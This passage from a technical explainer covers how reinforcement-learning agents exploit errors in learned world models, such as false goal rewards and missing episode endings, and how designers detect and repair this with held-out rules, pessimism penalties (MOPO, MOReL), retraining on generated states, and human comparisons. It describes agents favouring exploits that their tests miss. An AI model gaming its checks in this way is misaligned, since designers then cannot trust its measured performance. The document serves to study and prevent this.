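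Rules also can't catch errors they don't cover. If the rules cover only rewards and endings, an agent can pass through a wall, enter the goal and collect one reward without breaking them. A false success that gives one reward and ends the episode outside the goal doesn't break them either. A rule that links the reward to the agent's position would catch the false success. To catch errors nobody has thought of, the designer has to rely on real episodes or on people who judge whether a rollout looks realistic.

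Finally, the false value may not appear in any single rollout. The critic can add up a repeated reward over many updates, even though a one-step rollout can never contain two goal rewards. The rule that links reward and ending can still detect this. But if the error comes from the critic alone, as in the experiments of Sims and colleagues, every rollout can be correct, and only a comparison with real returns will reveal the error.

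### Why the test has to stay out of training

Penalising the agent for each violation or discarding the rollouts that break a rule may help, but the violation rate then stops being a fair test, because training favours exploits that the rule does not detect. Suppose the rule counts only rewards of at least 0.5. An agent could move to a spot where the model predicts a reward of 0.49 and an ending probability of 0.1 at each step. Staying there has a predicted value of about 4.5, more than four times that of the real goal, but the violation rate would be zero.

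Learned scores have the same weakness. Oh and Yun suggest using their anomaly score as a reward for improving world models, although they found that it favours videos in which the robot never touches the object. Alrasheed and colleagues use their score to correct predicted states and keep the version that scores best. They then measure the error against the true next state and find that a single correction reduces it by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. Without that measurement, the improved score would be little evidence of how much more accurate the predictions had become.

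A designer who trains on some of the rules should therefore reserve other rules, and the comparison with real episodes, for testing. Choosing between trained agents by their violation rate is a milder form of the same problem, since the chosen agent may be the one whose exploit the rule is worst at detecting.

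## Repairing the model and restraining the agent

Once the tests show that an agent exploits a wrong ending, the designer can correct the model or keep the agent away from the places where it is wrong. The choice depends mainly on access to the real environment, because new real data can correct the model directly. Without such data, the designer has to restrain the agent or ask people to judge imagined rollouts. (A shorter horizon, or a more random model like the one that helped the Doom agent, also limits exploitation, but neither corrects the ending.)

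### Collecting data where the agent exploits the model

An agent that tries its exploit in the real environment collects some data that can correct the model, but this data is a tiny share of the total. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 recorded steps lie in the faulty strip around a goal. If each training batch contains 1,000 steps drawn at random, only about one batch in five will include a step from the strip. To give the model more of this data, the designer can start extra episodes around the goal and sample steps near the goal's border more often during training.

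Selecting these steps by position is safer than selecting them by whether the episode ended there. If every step within a set distance of the goal appears ten times as often, the share of endings at each position stays the same, so the predicted probabilities can still be right. Repeating only the endings would make the predicted probabilities of ending too high.

The new episodes should include near misses, because the model needs them to learn where the reward begins. A handwritten policy that always steers straight into the goal provides examples of where episodes end, but few of a disc that stops just outside the goal and earns nothing.

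How much data the model needs also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Schiewer and colleagues point out that a trained policy soon keeps to a small part of the environment, so the model can be wrong elsewhere without much harm. They expect planners that start from random action sequences to need a model that is accurate across more of the environment.

Lower average error on the new data doesn't prove that the repair worked. The designer should save the starting states and actions of some exploitative rollouts, replay them in the retrained model and check the prediction that the agent relied on. This matters most for the upper-level model in Nav2d, because the system records a different abstract action from the one the agent chose. After retraining, the model might predict an ending with probability 0.98 for the recorded action but still only 0.1 for the chosen one, so lingering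 would look as valuable as before.

### Keeping abstract actions close to real ones

One way to close this gap is to limit the upper-level agent to a fixed list of abstract actions. Schiewer and colleagues tried this by sorting the recorded action sequences into clusters and assigning one abstract action to each cluster. Every abstract action then corresponds to at least one recorded sequence, and they argue that real data can eventually repair every error the agent could exploit.

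The guarantee is limited because an action that appears somewhere in the data may not appear near the goal. The agent could choose cluster 7 beside the goal when all the recorded examples of cluster 7 come from the far corner of the room. The lower level might then carry out movements from cluster 9, and the prediction for cluster 7 would again go uncorrected.

Discrete actions also performed poorly in their experiments. They suspect that the strong compression makes the upper level look random. For example, one cluster might contain all sequences that move the disc between five and seven diameters to the right. If the goal's edge is six diameters away, the same abstract action sometimes ends the episode and sometimes doesn't, depending on how far the disc actually moves.

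Schiewer and colleagues therefore kept continuous abstract actions and smoothed them with a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder represents each action sequence as a small cloud of points and draws a new point from the cloud each time it encodes the sequence. The goal, reward and ending stay the same while the abstract action varies slightly, so the model learns to ignore small variations. A correction for one abstract action then also applies to nearby ones.

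This makes exploitation less likely but doesn't prevent it. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the agent chooses an abstract action 0.6 away from the nearest recorded one, the smoothing will practically never reach it. A much wider cloud would, but the codes for different movements would then overlap and the model's predictions would get worse. The beta-VAE they used has a setting that controls this trade-off.

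Another option is to pass each abstract action through the autoencoder before the model receives it. The decoder would turn the agent's choice into eight real actions, and the encoder would turn those back into an abstract action. If the choice was unusual, the result should be closer to the recorded actions, and the agent would have to use it instead. This expectation is based on how autoencoders work and needs testing, because they can also behave unpredictably on inputs far from their training data.

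### Training the predictors on the model's own states

If the model can't represent the environment accurately, it will keep generating states that never occur in reality, even with more real data. Recorded data contain no rewards for these states, so Talvitie (2018) argues in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* that the reward predictor should learn from the states the model generates.

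His example is Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of -1, a hit in the middle of a target gives 20, and any other hit gives 10. The model predicts each pixel from a 7-by-5-pixel patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to show both the top of a target and the bullet beneath it, so the model predicts a malformed explosion.

This image never occurs in the real game, so a reward function could assign it any value and still be perfect for that game. If the function rewards only proper explosions, it assigns zero, and a planner counts the penalty for shooting but not the benefit. The most useful prediction is 20, because the shot would have earned that in the real game.

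Talvitie turns this into a bound on how far the model can misjudge the value of a policy. Imagine running the same actions in the real environment and in the model, from the same start. If Rₜ is the real reward at step t and R̂ₜ the reward predicted from the model's own state at that step, the error in value is at most the average of

|R₁ − R̂₁| + γ|R₂ − R̂₂| + γ²|R₃ − R̂₃| + …

The bound has no separate term for wrong states, so a malformed explosion adds nothing to it if the predicted reward is 20. The usual kind of bound treats every wrong state as if its reward were wrong by the largest possible amount. Talvitie proves that his bound is never looser than the usual kind.

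The training algorithm follows the same idea.

1. Choose a starting point. Half come from the agent's current plan, and nearly all the rest come from states that a good agent should visit.
2. Run the same sequence of actions in the real environment and in the model.
3. Store each state generated by the model together with the real reward at that step, and train the reward predictor on these pairs.
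4. Train the model to predict the next real state from its own generated state, so that it learns to recover from its errors.
5. Make a new plan and repeat.

Talvitie tested this with a planner that ran 50 random 20-step rollouts for each possible action, and averaged the results over 50 trials. With the 7-by-5 patch, the planner failed when it used the perfect reward function, even though the model had learned to recover from its own errors. It also did poorly with a reward predictor trained only on real states. With a predictor trained on the model's states, it did about as well as with a perfect model. In another version of the game, the targets' centres moved in a way the model couldn't predict, and training the predictor on the model's states again gave the best results.

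The experiments don't include episode endings, but the argument seems to carry over. In the Hopper example, the robot stays above the handwritten limit of 0.7 metres only because the model always predicts its height 3 centimetres too high. If training pairs the model's state at 0.71 metres with the real ending, a learned predictor can instead learn that episodes in this model end below about 0.73 metres.

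The model may continue after the real episode has ended, producing states with no real counterpart. It makes sense to label the episode as over in these states and to leave their rewards out of training. If the model's state barely changes while the agent sits in the goal, labelling the arrival with a reward of 1 and the next 14 steps with 0 would teach the reward predictor to output about 0.07, and the goal would lose nearly all its value.

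The method might also help with Nav2d's abstract actions. The designer could pair the state that the upper-level model predicts for the agent's chosen action with the reward and ending that actually followed. The correction would then apply to the action the agent chose, whatever code the autoencoder assigned to the recorded movements. However, the labels would depend on how well the lower level follows its goals, a dependence that Schiewer and colleagues designed their system to avoid.

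Talvitie's proof assumes a deterministic environment and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the current state, such as random actions. A trained policy breaks the second assumption. The designer can still replay the policy's imagined actions in the real environment, but the proof's guarantee no longer applies. Replaying them requires a simulator that the designer can reset.

### Pessimism when there are no new data

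An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its exploit. The usual response is pessimism, which means making uncertain predictions less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃ = r − λu

Here u estimates the model's error for the current state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u never understates the error and λ is large enough, the return in the penalised model can't exceed the real return. An agent that maximises the penalised return therefore has no incentive to seek out errors.

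The theoretical value of λ penalizes the agent heavily. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error estimate of only 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ. For the error estimate u, they train an ensemble, a group of models fitted separately to the same data. Each model predicts a spread as well as an average, and the largest spread serves as u. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the method to physical robots.

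*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions of the next state. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.

HALT is an artificial episode ending that keeps penalizing the agent, whereas a real ending gives zero reward from then on. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives zero reward, and the difference matters at the edge of a goal.

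Suppose an agent is next to its goal. It can enter the goal, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or stay at a spot outside where the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 and an ending probability of 0.1. The models' predictions differ for staying but match for entering. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring step penalties, the two choices have these values.

| | Enter the goal | Stay outside |
|---|---|---|
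| Real environment | 1 | 0 |
| Model without pessimism | 1 | 9.17 |
| Artificial ending that gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
| HALT with κ = 1 | 1 | −98 |

The agent still receives the false reward for the step that triggers the artificial ending. If no rewards followed that step, staying outside would be worth exactly as much as entering the goal. HALT gives a reward of −1 for every later step, which lowers the value of staying outside by 99 after discounting, so the agent enters the goal.

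An artificial ending that gives zero reward can even attract the agent when a task penalizes each step. In the standard version of Nav2d, walking ten steps to the goal brings a total penalty of about 0.1. If the agent can reach an uncertain spot in one step, it receives a penalty of only 0.01 and avoids the rest.

HALT has the opposite problem if the agent can enter the goal only by a step that the models disagree about. Entering the goal then also leads to −98, so the agent stays away. A gradual penalty like MOPO's can avoid this. With a penalty of 0.5 for the final step, entering the goal is still worth 0.5. But if the same penalty applies at the faulty spot, staying there is worth 4.6, so the agent still lingers. The penalty there must exceed 0.89 per step to make lingering worth less than 1. MOPO therefore works at the border only if its error estimate is clearly higher at the faulty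 spot than on the way into the goal.

#### What pessimism costs

Pessimism helped most when the task required behaviour that was missing from the data. Yu and colleagues gave their agent recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. Its average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. The method still worked at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90. On recordings of HalfCheetah, where the agent had less need for behaviour outside the data, removing the penalty made almost no difference to the average return.

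A pessimistic agent may also fail to reproduce good behaviour from the data. In one Hopper dataset, half the steps came from a fully trained policy. Imitating the data scored 111.9, where 100 is expert level, but MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this as a common problem with MOPO. Kidambi and colleagues scored 108.7 with MOReL on the same dataset, so pessimism doesn't always have this effect.

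MOReL's results depended heavily on the recorded data. On Walker2d, it reached an average return of 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,290 with the same amount of data from random actions. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that if the data don't cover what the best policy does, any method that learns only from those data must fall short of that policy in the worst case.

MOReL's settings were chosen by testing policies in the real environment, although the agent didn't train on those tests. A designer without access to that environment would have to guess the threshold. If it is too high, the exploit remains, and if it is too low, the agent may never enter the goal.

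#### When the models are confidently wrong

Both methods fail if the models make the same mistake and are confident about it. An error estimate of zero gives no penalty, however large λ is. Yu and colleagues recommend a larger λ when u understates the true error, but this also penalizes steps that the model predicts correctly. Suppose u is 0.02 at the faulty spot and 0.01 on ordinary steps. A penalty of 0.9 at the faulty spot requires λ = 45, which subtracts 0.45 from the reward for every ordinary step. An agent that needs ten steps to reach a goal worth 1 would lose about 4.5 in penalties.

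These penalties are particularly likely to miss wrong endings. MOReL compares only predicted next states, and MOPO's networks predict the next state and reward. If all the models correctly predict that the disc will stay where it is, MOReL detects no disagreement, even if the data don't show whether the episode should have ended. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that both methods assume a known reward function. Their guarantees therefore don't directly cover false rewards at the border.

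Yu and colleagues suggest extending their theory to learned rewards by treating the reward as part of the next state. One could presumably add the ending flag in the same way, so that disagreement about the ending also raises the penalty.

### Asking people which rollout looks real

Pessimism leaves the model unchanged. RENEW, a method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, tries to correct the model without new data from the environment. People choose the more realistic of two imagined rollouts, and the model then learns to make rollouts like the chosen one more probable.

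A rollout's score ℓ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its steps. The predicted chance that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_B − ℓ_A))

The loss is −log P, where P is the predicted chance that a person prefers the rollout they chose. When each rollout has one step, as in the experiments, P is the model's probability for the chosen step divided by the sum of its probabilities for both steps. Suppose the model gives probability 0.1 to a move that stops at a wall and 0.3 to one that passes through it. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If the person prefers the first, the loss is 1.39, and training reduces it by raising the probability of the first move relative to the second.

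Most random pairs would show steps that the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore chooses starting states in proportion to epistemic uncertainty, which it measures by the disagreement among three models. After each round of labels, it retrains the models and recalculates the disagreement.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, using models each trained on 500 real steps. They compared RENEW with a version that chose starting states uniformly, and gave both 1,600 labels.

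| Correctly predicted steps | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Uniform choice | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| RENEW | 97.2% | 94.9% |

In the smaller maze, RENEW removed about three quarters of the errors, while uniform choice removed a little under half. RENEW's advantage was much smaller in the larger maze. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while uniform choice made it worse by damaging predictions that had been right.

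Labels are a poor substitute for real steps when real steps are available. A model trained only on comparisons needed around a million labels to reach an error similar to that of one trained on 1,000 real steps. In two small tasks with continuous states, which are more like Nav2d, uniform choice beat RENEW when each query compared two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a less reliable sign of error in such tasks.

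In these experiments, a program that knew the true next state supplied the labels instead of people, so the results don't account for human mistakes. The environments were also small, and the study measured prediction error and uncertainty without training a policy to see whether it still exploited the repaired model. An agent needs only one remaining gap in a wall, so 97.2% accuracy might not be enough to stop it.

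RENEW also corrects only the next state, so in its present form it can't repair an ending predictor. One could add the predicted probability of the ending flag to the score and show people whether each rollout stops, so that they could reject a rollout in which the disc enters the goal and the episode continues. In Nav2d it would be easier to write the rule directly, but comparisons could help where people can recognise an ending that is hard to define, such as a robot losing its grip on an object. Choosing queries by how much the models disagree would still miss places where they are all confidently wrong.

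### Choosing a remedy and testing it again

| Diagnosis | With access to the real environment | Without new real data |
|---|---|---|
| The ending is wrong near the border even with recorded actions | Collect entries and near misses there | Write the ending rule by hand if the task allows it |
| The ending is right with recorded actions but wrong with the agent's abstract actions | Smooth the abstract actions, and pair the model's predictions with what really followed | Keep the agent close to recorded abstract actions |
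| The ending predictor is right on real states but wrong on generated ones | Train it on the model's states with real endings | Use pessimism about the next state |
| Several models disagree about the ending | Collect data where they disagree | Add this disagreement to a MOPO penalty or a MOReL threshold |
| The models agree, but people can see that the movement is impossible | Replay the actions and train on the result | Collect comparisons, choosing some at random |
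| Every rollout is correct, but the critic's value is too high | Change how the critic learns | The same |

A designer can combine these remedies, for example by restraining the agent with a penalty while collecting border data, then reducing the penalty as the model improves.

To find out whether the repair worked, the designer should run four checks.

1. Replay the saved exploitative rollouts in the repaired model. None should now give more goal reward than the real task allows.
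2. Train the agent again in the repaired model and measure the violation rate on its new rollouts, using some rules that played no part in the repair. The old exploit may be gone while a new one has appeared a short distance away.
3. Compare the agent's predicted and real returns. With MOPO or MOReL, the prediction should normally be lower than the real return. If it is clearly higher, the agent has probably found an error that the uncertainty estimate missed.
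4. Count how often the agent completes the real task. An agent that is too cautious to approach its goal will break no rules and predict its low return correctly.

The last check needs about 80 real episodes before the repair and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80%. The designer should also repeat the training several times, because one agent may avoid an exploit that another finds.
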